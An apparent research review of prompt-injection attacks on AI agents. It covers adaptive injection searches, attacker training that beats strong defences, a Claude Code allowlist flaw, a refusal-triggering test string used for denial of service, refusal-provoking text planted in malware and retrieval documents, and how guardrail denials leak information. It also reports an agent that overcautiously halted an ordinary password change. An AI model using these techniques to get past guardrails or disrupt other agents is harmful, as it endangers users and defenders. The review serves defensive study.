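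Lowd and Meek studied linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. When features can take any numerical value, a spammer can work out all the weights to any precision with a manageable number of queries, using the same halving idea as the invoice search. The weights are much harder to work out when features are only present or absent, as words are. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given word ever affects the outcome is NP-complete, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Yet they also found an efficient method that, without requiring the spammer to understand the filter, always produces a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

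To test this, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. The simulated spammer could change words from a list of either 1,000 or 23,000. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the spammer never found a first useful clue. In more than half of the other runs, the method found a message within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and the worst result was 50% above it. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that someone who knew about spam filters could succeed with far fewer queries.

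Recent searches for injections that work on agents use far fewer queries. *SecPO* (2026), which introduces a method of the same name for training models to resist injections, reports an automated attack with up to 800 attempts at each of 80 simulated agent tasks. Successful attacks took a median of 13 queries against an undefended Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and 96 after it had SecPO training. The median was 29 for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

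These medians exclude the tasks on which the attack failed. The attack succeeded on 90% of tasks against Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 11.3% against GPT-5.5, so the models differ greatly in resistance despite their identical medians. The counts also don't measure how much the attacker learned about either model's rules. A successful run produces one injection that worked on one task, and the attacker may have to start again on the next.

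## Do injections succeed more often when the attacker can observe the agent?

Injections usually succeed more often when the attacker can observe the agent, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from observing. An attacker who watches the agent and revises the injection also makes many more attempts than one who sends a single email, and researchers often give that attacker a stronger language model to write with. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran experiments that varied some of these factors one at a time.

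### A hundred harmless actions

Their test has 100 scenarios, each of which gives an agent tools for two unrelated kinds of work. In one, a user asks for a tutoring session, and the agent also has tools for recording health data. The agent makes the calls needed to book the session, and the result of the last call contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the agent next records a particular blood pressure and heart rate that the user never mentioned.

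Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless actions for the injections, such as recording a heart rate, because they wanted to measure whether a model mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction. A model that makes this mistake might still decline to delete someone's files because it recognises the harm. But a harmless action also gives the agent little reason to refuse, so in most failed attacks it presumably ignored the text and confirmed the booking. This limits what the experiment can show about the value of seeing refusals, though it is informative about other signals.

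Sixteen copies of a language model play the attacker. They work in parallel, share notes and compare their best results, and each can test 20 injections, which makes 320 attempts per scenario. After each attempt they get a score. The score is 0 if the agent calls no tool or the wrong one, 0.4 if it calls the right one, and closer to 1 as the agent fills in more of the details the way the attacker wanted. Even a failed attempt can therefore show the attacker that it is getting close, whereas the invoice fraudster only learns whether the money arrived.

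The attack resistance rate (ARR) is the share of scenarios in which no attempt within the budget succeeds. The strongest attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model. When Argon was also the target, its ARR was 87% after 150 attempts and 66% after the full 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller model, had an ARR of 34% after 150 attempts and 10% after 320. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had an ARR of 5% or less after 150 attempts and 1% after 320.

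These figures are for the models alone, with Google's safety classifiers and other protections outside the model switched off. The researchers left the protections on in a smaller test of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks. GLM-5.3 was allowed only 25 attempts and succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of the 80 scenarios. With the protections off, the same attacker had succeeded against the same model in about 89% of the harmless scenarios. The two tests differ in the number of attempts allowed and in the attacker's goals, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the protections.

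### Seeing the agent's reasoning

In most of these runs, the attacker could not see the agent's reasoning trace. Kurakin and colleagues repeated some of them with the full trace visible, using Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker. ARR after 150 attempts fell from 73% to 61% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 100% to 92% for Argon. It fell by only 2 points for two older models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash.

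With 100 scenarios, some of this could be luck. If a model's true ARR is 73%, a fresh set of 100 similar scenarios would usually give a figure between 64% and 82%. The paper also seems to report one pairing twice under the same conditions, with different results. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks Gemini 3.6 Flash, the ARR is 11% in one place and 17% in the other.

A 2-point difference is therefore not evidence of an effect. The 12-point drop is suggestive, since a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time even if seeing the reasoning made no difference (treating the two runs as independent). Argon's 8-point drop is stronger evidence, despite being smaller. Argon lost no scenarios with its reasoning hidden, so all eight changes went the same way, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The average drop across the four models is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 5.

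This effect is much smaller than in Kaneko and Baldwin's 2025 estimates, where a visible trace cut the queries an attack needed from about a thousand to a few dozen. Part of the reason is that the two studies measure different things. ARR after 150 attempts changes only if an attack that would have failed in all 150 now succeeds. If seeing the trace makes an injection work on the 10th attempt instead of the 100th, the attacker needs 90 fewer attempts, but the ARR stays the same.

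The different measures probably don't account for the whole gap. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, roughly doubling the number of attempts lowered the model's ARR by 24 points. If seeing the trace let an attacker do about as well in 150 attempts as in 1,500 without it, a drop of only 12 points would be surprising, though this comparison is rough because the two drops come from different attackers. A likelier reason is that the attacker already had a graded score after every attempt. Someone who knows that the agent picked the right tool and got two of three details right has less to gain from reading why. The tasks also differ, since Kaneko and Baldwin did not test injections against agents.

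An attacker with only yes/no feedback might gain more from seeing the agent's reasoning than this one did. A stronger attacker such as Argon might too, but Kurakin and colleagues don't report its results with a visible trace.

### Keeping a record of what worked

Another of their tests found a much larger effect. Normally the attacker starts each scenario with a fixed collection of approaches that have worked before. The researchers compared this with a collection that stays empty and with one that starts empty but grows each time an attack succeeds, so that the attacker carries over what it learned from one scenario to the next. All the attacks targeted Gemini 3.8 Flash.

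| Attacker | Nothing on record | Fixed record from an older Gemini | Growing record from this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 34% | 5% |

The figures are ARR after 150 attempts. Each attacker's ARR was 30 points higher with a growing record than with a fixed one, far more than sampling error would explain. With the growing record, Argon had a higher ARR after 150 attempts than the 10% it had reached after 320 attempts with the fixed record.

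The two kinds of record differ in where the knowledge came from. The researchers had built the fixed one by attacking an older version of Gemini, and it improved Argon's result by only one point, presumably because Argon could work out most of its contents unaided. Argon could not work out in advance how this particular model would respond. Once it could carry that knowledge from one scenario to the next, its attacks succeeded almost every time. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how much the knowledge an outsider could build up on a test account would help an attack.

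Still, each attacker was run only once. In a run with a growing record, the scenarios also affect each other, because a lucky success early on helps with all the later ones. The usual margins of error assume that the scenarios are independent. A second run in a different order could give a result well away from 5%, though it is unlikely to be as high as 35%.

The growing record contains only successful attempts, so this test shows the value of knowing what a model will follow but not the value of knowing what it refuses.

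### Telling the attacker more about each failure

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker much closer to the fraudster. The attacker plants one injection in something that many users' agents will read, such as a hotel review, and learns only how many times the injection worked. In the paper's example, the injection redirects a payment to the attacker's account, so the attacker can count the payments that arrive but not the failures. A language model then writes a new version of the injection, and the attack ends after six rounds.

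Even this limited feedback helped the attacker. One target was an agent running on GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, behind a guardrail called PIGuard, which removes sentences that look like injections before the agent reads them. A standard, fixed injection never succeeded against this combination, but after six rounds of revision, injections succeeded 28.0% of the time.

Ma and colleagues then tested both more and less detailed feedback. In the more detailed variant, the attacker got a separate yes or no for each user request instead of a total. On the travel tasks, which had been the hardest to attack, the success rate rose from 8.6% (12 of 140 cases) to 15.7% (22 of 140). But this variant also makes the attacker's job easier, because the attacker can fit an injection to each request instead of needing one that works whatever the user has asked for. Extra rounds also helped most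 on the travel tasks, so a longer search may have found some of the added successes without the finer feedback.

In the other variant, the attacker was told whether the guardrail had filtered each failed attempt or the agent had ignored it, and was also shown the guardrail's internal scores. This is far more than an outsider would normally know, yet the overall success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. Ma and colleagues explain that when the attacking model was told that the filter was catching its text, it concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent had no reason to follow.

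The result shows that information about a defence can lead an attacker to focus on beating the defence instead of completing the attack. It is not enough evidence to conclude that companies can safely publish their guardrail's scores. The drop amounts to 18 cases out of 389, many of them related, with one target and one attacking model. Just replacing the attacking model changed the result by up to 3 points. A better attacker might have kept both goals in view, and a person almost certainly would have.

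In *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the attacking model gets a different instruction depending on whether the defence blocked its previous attempt, the target ignored it, or the cause of failure is unknown. *PIArena* tests this attack mostly on text tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. On average, the attack succeeded 79% of the time against PIGuard, compared with 22% for a fixed injection. Against PISanitizer, a defence that cleans the text before the model reads it, the attack succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 4% for the fixed injection. It succeeded less often against SecAlign++, a defence that trains the model itself, at 21% compared with 7%.

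These are big differences, but the attack uses feedback only after an entire first batch of injections, written in ten different ways, has failed. If any injection in that batch succeeds, the attack stops. Some of the improvement over a single fixed injection must therefore come from the greater number and variety of attempts, and the averages don't separate that from the effect of feedback.

The attacker in *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the most information. The study introduces a defence, also named AttriGuard, that reruns each step with the outside content toned down and blocks any tool call that no longer appears. The attacker gets a written description of this defence and, after each attempt, a summary that includes which tool calls the defence blocked and the intermediate signals behind those decisions. The results below are for 61 AgentDojo cases, with up to 200 attempts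 at each and Gemini 2.5 as the agent's model.

| Defence | Fixed injection | Informed attacker, 200 attempts | Informed attacker, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 82% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 5% | 52% | 57% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 7% | 7% |

An attacker who knows exactly which calls a defence blocks evidently succeeds often against some defences and rarely against others. Every defence in the table faced the same well-informed attacker, so the table can't show how much it helped the attacker to learn that a call had been blocked. AttriGuard's 7% is also only 4 cases out of 61, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 16%. He and colleagues found in the search records that the attacker had used its knowledge to aim text at the defence itself, without success. Nearly all of the few successful attacks aimed only to make the agent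 open a web page, which it might plausibly have done for the user anyway.

### When every attempt fails

An attacker learns from the difference between attempts that work and attempts that don't. If the answer is always "failed", it carries no information.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, show what this does to an attacker that learns by reinforcement, which means trying things and adjusting towards whatever is rewarded. They train a small language model to write injections, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A standard method, GRPO, has the model write a group of injections for the same task and grades each one against the rest of the group:

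A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

r_i is the reward for injection i, r̄ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, with a tiny constant added so that it is never zero. Training makes the model more likely to produce injections with a high grade A and less likely to produce those with a low one. If one injection out of ten succeeds, it gets a grade of 3 and each of the others gets about −0.33. If all ten fail, every grade is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

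A strong defence makes most groups look like that. Yin and colleagues found that the occasional success can also hurt training, because the model copies it closely, its injections become more alike, and it stops trying anything new before it has found an approach that works in general. To prevent this, they reward variety while successes are rare and give each success more weight in training.

The comparison of the two methods used Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model specially trained to resist injections. Both attackers started from the same language model and learned from the same 100 examples with the same yes/no reward. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the attacker trained with standard GRPO succeeded in 5% of single attempts, and the one trained with the improved method succeeded in 87%. Removing the reward for variety from the improved method lowered its success rate to 9%, and removing the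 extra weight on successes lowered it to 57%.

A company that tested this defence with the standard method would have seen the search stall and might have concluded that the model was about 95% secure, when the stall came from how the attacker learned. Yin and colleagues saw a similar plateau with GPT-5 nano, where their attacker succeeded within ten tries in 38% of AgentDojo cases. To test whether this was a real limit, they gave the attacker more varied training examples, and the figure rose to 75%.

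The 100 training examples all came from one set of questions about short documents, while the other 12 benchmarks included long reports and computer code. The attacker could evidently use feedback from one kind of task to attack others where it had never seen the defended model respond. Keeping a victim's session private may therefore not stop an attacker from learning how the model responds. This requires unlimited access to the same model elsewhere, though, which is easy to get for an open model and harder for a commercial agent whose provider watches for testing.

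An attacker who sees only "failed" also can't tell a resistant agent from an overcautious one. In *RAISED*, a study of how to train agents against injections, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to change a password without further help. The original model finds the verification code with its tools and completes the change. After training with an earlier kind of defence, the model stops and asks the user for the code, even though there was no injection. It had apparently learned to distrust any guidance that arrives through a tool, so it escalated an ordinary step.

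An agent that leaves work unfinished can also have a lower attack success rate, so Dhouib and colleagues report completed tasks alongside successful attacks. On AgentDojo, their training method cut the success rate of injections against Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised the share of user tasks it completed under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%. These injections were written without reference to the defended model. PIGuard looked perfect against injections of that kind until Ma and colleagues allowed six rounds of revision. The 1.0% is therefore best read as a result for attackers who don't observe the agent.

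### Earlier tests and human attackers

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested defences with fixed injections, which had largely stopped working on leading models by the middle of that year. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which argued that real attackers see the defence first and then adapt. Kurakin and colleagues report that the study's attacks got past twelve well-known defences and raised success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%. Ma and colleagues add that the attackers had full knowledge of each defence and large amounts of computing power, and that people often helped to write the injections. The study is therefore a good test of the worst case, but it leaves open which of those advantages raised the success rates.

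The same thing had happened in image recognition research. As Ma and colleagues recount, defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks failed in 2018 when researchers adapted the attacks to them. In 2020 another team broke thirteen more defences, even though their developers had already tested them against adaptive attackers. A developer's own adaptive attack can be weak, much as Yin and colleagues' standard training was.

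The most direct evidence on human attackers comes from the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, in which people who could watch the agent successfully injected prompts into leading models. By autumn 2026, however, injections collected from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to Google DeepMind figures cited by Kurakin and colleagues.

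The people who wrote those injections had been watching other models, so this result doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved. Reusing their text on a new model is a fixed attack, with no feedback from that model. When Kurakin and colleagues' automated attacker could observe Argon itself, it succeeded in 34% of scenarios. Its goals were harmless, which probably made them easier to achieve than the competition's, so feedback can't explain the whole difference. Nobody has reported how human participants would do if they started afresh on the newest models.

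### More attempts, better feedback or a better attacker

An adaptive attacker usually has all three advantages over a fixed injection, and a headline result such as "0% to 82%" reflects their combined effect. A few of the comparisons above mainly change one advantage. The table gives attack success rates, so the ARR figures from Kurakin and colleagues are subtracted from 100%.

| What changed | Target | Success rate | Study |
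|---|---|---|---|
| 150 attempts to 320 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% to 90% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| 2 rounds to 12 | GPT-4o mini with PIGuard | 26% to 31% | Ma and colleagues |
| Reasoning hidden to visible | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% to 39% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Count of successes to reasons and filter scores | GPT-4o mini with PIGuard | 28% to 23% | Ma and colleagues |
| Attacker from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% to 66% | Kurakin and colleagues |
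| Standard training of the attacker to improved training | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 5% to 87% | Yin and colleagues |

The biggest changes in the table come from a better attacker. With the same number of attempts and the same feedback, Argon beat the target more than twice as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ability mattered less in Ma and colleagues' test, where three attacking models finished within about 3 points of each other and DeepSeek-v4-Pro did slightly worse than the smaller DeepSeek-v4-Flash. With only six rounds and a bare count of successes, a stronger model may not have had much to exploit.

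Repeated attempts help less than they would if each had an independent chance of success. Yin and colleagues' standard attacker succeeded on 5% of attempts on average, but ten attempts produced a success only 13% of the time, compared with about 40% if the attempts had been independent. Some targets are harder than others, and an attacker that keeps writing nearly the same injection keeps failing on the same ones. Returns also diminished in the longer test by He and colleagues, where going from 200 attempts to 500 broke only nine more cases across the four defences.

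The effect of feedback is the hardest to estimate because it depends on the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon was the better attacker partly because its copies checked the shared scores more often and converged on promising leads sooner. The weaker models had access to the same scores but used them less. Part of the difference in attacker ability shown in the table is therefore a difference in the ability to learn from feedback, and no single number for the value of feedback will hold for every attacker.

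The user's request also affects how often injections succeed. Ma and colleagues sorted their tasks by how much the user had left for outside content to decide. With PIGuard in place, injections succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the action and every detail, and in 54.2% of cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. There were only 24 cases where the user deferred to a document, but the pattern also appeared with other filters. The accounts agent falls in between, because the company has told it to pay invoices but the amount and the payee come from the invoice.

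### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments changes only whether the attacker can see a refusal or an escalation. Ma and colleagues come closest when they tell the attacker that the guardrail filtered its text, but they also reveal the guardrail's scores. Their guardrail removes sentences without stopping the agent, so it doesn't produce a refusal that a user would see. Kurakin and colleagues vary whether the attacker can see the agent's reasoning, but they test actions that an agent has little reason to refuse. None of the tests covers escalation, because none includes a person who approves or rejects what the agent proposes.

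A suitable test could use existing methods. It would compare two conditions with the same agent, attacking model and number of attempts. In one, the attacker would learn only whether each injection succeeded. In the other, it would also learn whether the agent had ignored a failed injection, refused or escalated. The agent would have to do each of these fairly often, which rules out models like Gemini 2.5 Flash that hardly ever refuse.

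Answering this question reliably would take more scenarios than these studies used. Reliably detecting a drop in ARR from 73% to 61% would take about 240 scenarios in each condition, and detecting a drop half that size would take about 900. Running both conditions on the same scenarios would reduce these numbers somewhat. The tests would also need to penalize the attacker for triggering escalations. A simulated attacker can trigger a hundred approval requests and carry on, but a fraudster whose invoices are repeatedly sent to the finance manager for approval may not get that many tries.

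## What have flaws in deployed agents shown?

An attacker who knows how a deployed agent behaves can keep to actions the agent takes without asking, as the fraudster does by billing just under the payment limit. The attacker can also trigger a refusal on purpose to stop the agent from doing something the attacker doesn't want. Researchers and companies have published cases of both.

### An allowlist that was too broad

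Claude Code runs commands on the user's own computer. Early versions asked the user to confirm a command unless it was on a built-in allowlist of commands considered safe. In August 2025 a flaw in that list was listed as CVE-2025-55284 in the CVE catalogue, a public register of software flaws run by the non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) describes an allowlist broad enough for the agent to read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation. The attacker first had to get hostile content into the material the agent was reading.

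Everyone who installed a given version got the same default list. An attacker could therefore install Claude Code and see which commands ran without a prompt, and the victim would not see this testing. The attacker could then expect the same commands to run without a prompt on the victim's computer, unless the victim had changed the settings.

A command outside the list would have triggered a confirmation request, which might have alerted the user that something was wrong, but an injection could avoid this by using only commands on the list.

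Unlike the payment limit in the invoice example, this allowlist did not cap the loss from each attack. It controlled which commands could run, but the harm from a leak depends on which file the agent reads and who receives it. Coding agents routinely read files and use the network for legitimate work. MITRE's record lists the possible damage to confidentiality as high and the overall severity as 7.1 out of 10. The attacker needed no account on the victim's machine, and the victim only had to use the agent normally.

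Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4, but the public advisories don't explain how it changed the list. The fix concerned permissions. A model that followed an injection could no longer use the flaw to read and send a file without the user being asked, but there is no reason to think the fix made the model less likely to follow one. By the time the record appeared, copies of Claude Code that update automatically already had the fix, and Anthropic had forced the remaining old versions to update.

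OSV, a database of flaws in open-source packages, carries the same advisory and credits the outside researcher who reported the problem. Two days after publication, the American cybersecurity agency CISA marked the record "Exploitation: none", meaning it knew of no attacks using the flaw. Still, someone could have used it earlier without being noticed. An attacker might also have guessed a command on the list without ever seeing the list.

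Many agents now leave such decisions to a model, and nobody can simply read its boundaries off a list. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, observed in 2026 that attackers can still infer a model's thresholds by repeatedly revising their content in response to its outputs.

### A string that made Claude stop

Claude can send its answer in pieces as it writes, and from the Claude 4 models onwards a separate classifier could cut the answer off partway through. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that software built on Claude then receives a code marking a refusal, with no message to show the user. The software has to handle the unfinished answer and supply its own explanation.

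Frichette explains in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that without the test string Anthropic published, a developer testing this would have had to write a prompt that broke Anthropic's policies and rely on the classifier to catch it. The string triggered the refusal on demand. Antivirus companies similarly use a harmless test file that their products all flag.

The string also worked in text the developer had not written, such as a support ticket, a retrieved document, a tool's output or another person's message in a shared chat. Olejnik, a security researcher, gives the example of an automated assessment that accepts a design document or source code. If the submission contained the string, the run could end before the model checked anything. Whether the submission then passed would depend on how the surrounding software handled a missing answer.

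The string could also reveal which company's model a product used. Frichette points out that it was specific to Claude, so a product that stopped when it read the string was probably running on Claude. An attacker could then prepare an injection for that model.

A single refusal could keep blocking a conversation because the application sent the stored conversation back to the model with every new request, and the model refused again if the string was still in it. Anthropic told developers in its documentation to remove or rewrite the refused turn before continuing. An application that didn't do this could stay blocked until somebody cleaned up its records.

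In *The Refusal String Attack*, an AI agent built on Claude gives a first-person account of such a failure (clawtom, 2026). Someone had put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, where editors leave each other messages, and each scheduled run that fetched the page then stopped. The logs showed policy violations instead of errors, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong. Its operator took away its Wikipedia task, but the runs kept failing. By the agent's account, finding the cause took twelve hours, and the operator then had to clear the stored context as well as filter out the string.

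Gizmodo reported that the same agent's "killswitch" had not worked. Both accounts could be partly right if the string stopped the scheduled runs while the agent carried on in other sessions, but neither establishes whether that happened. A language model wrote the first-person account, so details such as the twelve hours may be unreliable, but the persistent failures do fit Anthropic's documentation.

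Some people also used the string just to be left alone. In another first-person account, *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding it to every page of a personal blog after receiving a lot of spam written with language models. When Aphyr asked Claude about a page containing the string, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. The block didn't always work because Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching a new one, and Aphyr expected the change to take a few days to have its full effect. The post shows that the string could stop a chat, but not that it reduced the spam. The string would also have stopped Claude from summarizing a page for an ordinary reader.

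One commenter complained that publicising the trick would lead someone to build a tool that removed the string. Aphyr replied that anyone who wanted to keep it secret should ask Anthropic to take it out of the documentation.

Frichette argues that the risk came from applications that give the model untrusted content without safeguards, and that the string was not a vulnerability in Claude itself. Applications could have filtered out the string, but the provider could act too. Frichette, a third party, reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had patched the behaviour so that the string no longer triggered the refusal, but doesn't explain what Anthropic changed.

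### Documents that make a model refuse

An attacker can trigger a refusal without a special string, because some subjects make most models refuse. Researchers had already studied related attacks on retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and give the best matches to a model along with the user's question. For example, a business owner might want such a system to stop answering questions about the business's bad reviews. A refusal suits this purpose better than a false answer because it contains no claims to fact-check.

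In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) let an attacker add one document to the collection and revise it while watching the system's answers. The attacker knew the question in advance but not which model the system used. Against six open models, all old by today's standards, the finished document blocked between 28% and 73% of questions that the system had previously answered. The search took about 160 rounds on average, with 32 new versions in each, or roughly 5,000 answers from the system.

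Those documents seldom worked on models other than the one the attacker had observed. In one set of tests, they blocked 32% to 72% of questions on that model, but at most 19% on any of the other five. This method therefore depended heavily on observing the particular target. Observation mattered less in general, because a plain instruction to refuse, written without observing any model, blocked up to 90% of questions in some setups. Like any injection, however, that instruction fails if the model ignores instructions in documents.

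Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on an existing safety benchmark tended to be easier to block. They suggest that such benchmarks partly reward reluctance to answer, which the attack exploits. The pattern is only suggestive because it comes from a few older models.

In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker knows the users' questions and plants documents containing a request that models are commonly known to refuse. The attacker never queries the model. On one of three question sets, the attack blocked answers to between 65% and 97% of the targeted questions, depending on the model. On the other two, the range was 25% to 69%. For GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models at the time, the figures were 79% on the first set and about 25% on each of the others.

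A model could overlook the forbidden request and answer the user from the other documents, so Suo and colleagues added text to draw the model's attention to it. This makes the attack partly an ordinary injection, which should work less well on a model that ignores planted instructions. A guardrail that scans the whole input might still react to the request's subject, even if the model ignores the added text.

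Users might not notice the extra refusals such an attack causes. On the question set with the highest attack success rates, the system had already failed to answer 43% of questions before anyone added a malicious document. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies documents that lead to vague non-answers rather than explicit refusals.

### Malware that provokes a refusal

By 2026 attackers were trying the same thing on AI tools that inspect software for malicious code. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through the packages programmers download. The worm's author had added text on a subject that models refuse to discuss. The text had no effect when the program ran and was there only for a model to read.

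Cohen, who works for the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models through chat windows, programming interfaces and a coding agent. Some setups refused, while others read the whole file and identified both the planted text and the malicious code. One model caught the malware when Cohen used its chatbot, but a guardrail blocked its response when he used the programming interface. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal. A more capable model would not have helped there, because the model was already finding the malware. These results are for one file, and Cohen expects them to change as companies adjust their guardrails.

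A refusal lets the malware through only if the scanner's software treats "no answer" as "nothing found". Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a missing result and sending the file for other checks. The planted text can also expose the malware, since ordinary software has little reason to contain it. Conventional detection still works, including searches for known patterns and rules based on a program's behaviour, according to an analysis of a similar file quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026).

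State-linked attackers have tried it as well. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026), the security company ESET found refusal-provoking text in a script that a Russia-aligned group used to download more malware in attacks on targets in Ukraine. This is good evidence that the group expected some defenders to use AI, but it doesn't show whether any scanner refused.

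Attackers could provoke escalations too. ITmedia (2026), a Japanese technology news site, reports ESET's warning that someone might steer an agent towards an action that needs human review and then exploit the delay. ESET describes this as a possibility, not something it has seen. In the invoice example, a fraudster could send many invoices just above the payment limit to keep the finance manager busy while smaller ones went through.

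### How common and how useful?

Methods for disrupting AI analysis are evidently spreading. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that the security group Cisco Talos traced one piece of text meant to suppress AI analysis to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. The same technique turned up in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers. Talos found such samples by searching file metadata, without running the files. This kind of search can show that malware authors are copying each other, but not how often a scanner reads the text or stops because of it.

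Nobody can calculate a rate from the published cases, because there is no count of all the agents and scanners that attackers have tried. The cases are also a skewed sample, because someone had to notice each one and decide to publish it. People will eventually notice a workflow that stops every day, but they may not notice a file that leaves the computer without a prompt to the user.

Case reports also can't show how much the attacker's knowledge helped, since that would require comparing the same attack by someone without it. But the knowledge plainly mattered more in some cases than in others. Nobody would have guessed a long, arbitrary test string, so attacks that used it depended entirely on Anthropic's documentation or on someone who had read it. Knowing Claude Code's allowlist would have spared an attacker some risky guesses. The malware authors may have needed no inside knowledge,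 since anyone who has used a chatbot knows roughly what it will refuse to discuss.

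## Which defences reduce what an agent reveals, and at what cost?

Cryptographers faced this problem with servers whose error messages leaked secrets. Many encryption systems work on fixed-length blocks, so the sender fills the last block with padding in a known pattern. In 2002, Serge Vaudenay studied servers that returned one error when the padding was wrong and a different one when the padding was right but a later check failed.

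An attacker who had intercepted an encrypted message could alter one byte, send the message to such a server and see which error came back. A byte has 256 possible values, so within 256 attempts one altered version would pass the padding check, and the attacker could then calculate one byte of the original text without learning the key. Recovering a 16-byte block this way takes about 2,000 attempts on average, while guessing the whole block at once could take 2^128, a number with 39 digits.

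The remedy was to make the failures look alike. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, adopted a single error for both cases, but the time servers took to produce it still varied slightly with which check had failed, and attackers could measure the difference. Programmers then had to make the server do the same work whichever check failed. This was hard to get exactly right, and the 2018 version of TLS dropped that kind of encryption.

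*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) cites Vaudenay's attack as a precedent for agents. When a guardrail blocks an agent's action and explains why, an attacker who can read the explanation learns what to try next. However, a server can reject a corrupted message without explanation because an honest sender will resend it, whereas an agent that gets no explanation may be unable to finish the user's task.

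### Refusals that all look alike

A uniform refusal has the same wording, code and timing whichever rule or component triggered it, so an outsider who receives one learns only that something failed.

Products often fall short of this. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) reproduces an error message from Microsoft's Azure service saying that the prompt triggered its content management policy. Anyone who receives it knows that a filter outside the model stopped the request. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 returned a general usage-policy refusal, while Claude Fable 5 returned a notice naming the classifiers involved. Models' own refusals have also become less uniform. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of the 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, an older model, were identical, while newer models varied their wording and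 gave reasons.

A refusal written by the model can even contain the secret it is protecting. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) examined 895 trials in which a model already had a protected value in its input and an adversarial request asked for it. The value appeared in 52 final answers, 27 of which were refusals. Using a fixed refusal written by the developer prevents this kind of leak.

Designers of agent software disagree about how much a denial should explain. In *KAIJU* (2026), a design for running agents, the model writes its whole plan before a separate gate checks each step. A blocked step fails with a generic error that doesn't identify the rule it broke, so the model can't rephrase the step to get around that rule. This claim is based on the design, and *KAIJU* doesn't measure how much this approach hinders attackers. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026)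 instead gives the agent the reason for a block and a suggestion, so that the agent can stop or change course rather than retry.

*MetaPermit* (2026) describes an access-control system for agents. In a small test of the drawbacks of withholding information in denials, its developers reran 70 attack cases with three kinds of denial.

| What the agent received | User tasks completed | Tasks completed after a denial | Attacks that succeeded |
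|---|---|---|---|
| The condition that failed | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| A generic denial | 53% | 33% | 0% |
| Nothing | 50% | 35% | 3% |

Explaining the denial saved only five more user tasks than the generic message did, so the exact benefit is uncertain. After a silent denial, 77% of agents triggered at least one more denial. This makes monitoring harder, because a confused agent and an agent under attack both produce a string of failed tool calls. The test was designed to measure whether agents recover, so its low attack rates are weak evidence about an attacker who reads the denial and revises the injection.

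Man and colleagues tested such an attacker. In their example, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment after a notice from the landlord. The notice raises the rent by €100, but the attacker has added an instruction to send the money to a new account. The guardrail blocks the payment. If it gives no reason, the attack fails, but the agent also fails to make the rent increase. If it explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the agent looks for a second record and the attacker forges one. It is safer for the guardrail to explain that the user asked to change the amount, not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the attacker doesn't learn of a condition that a forged document could meet.

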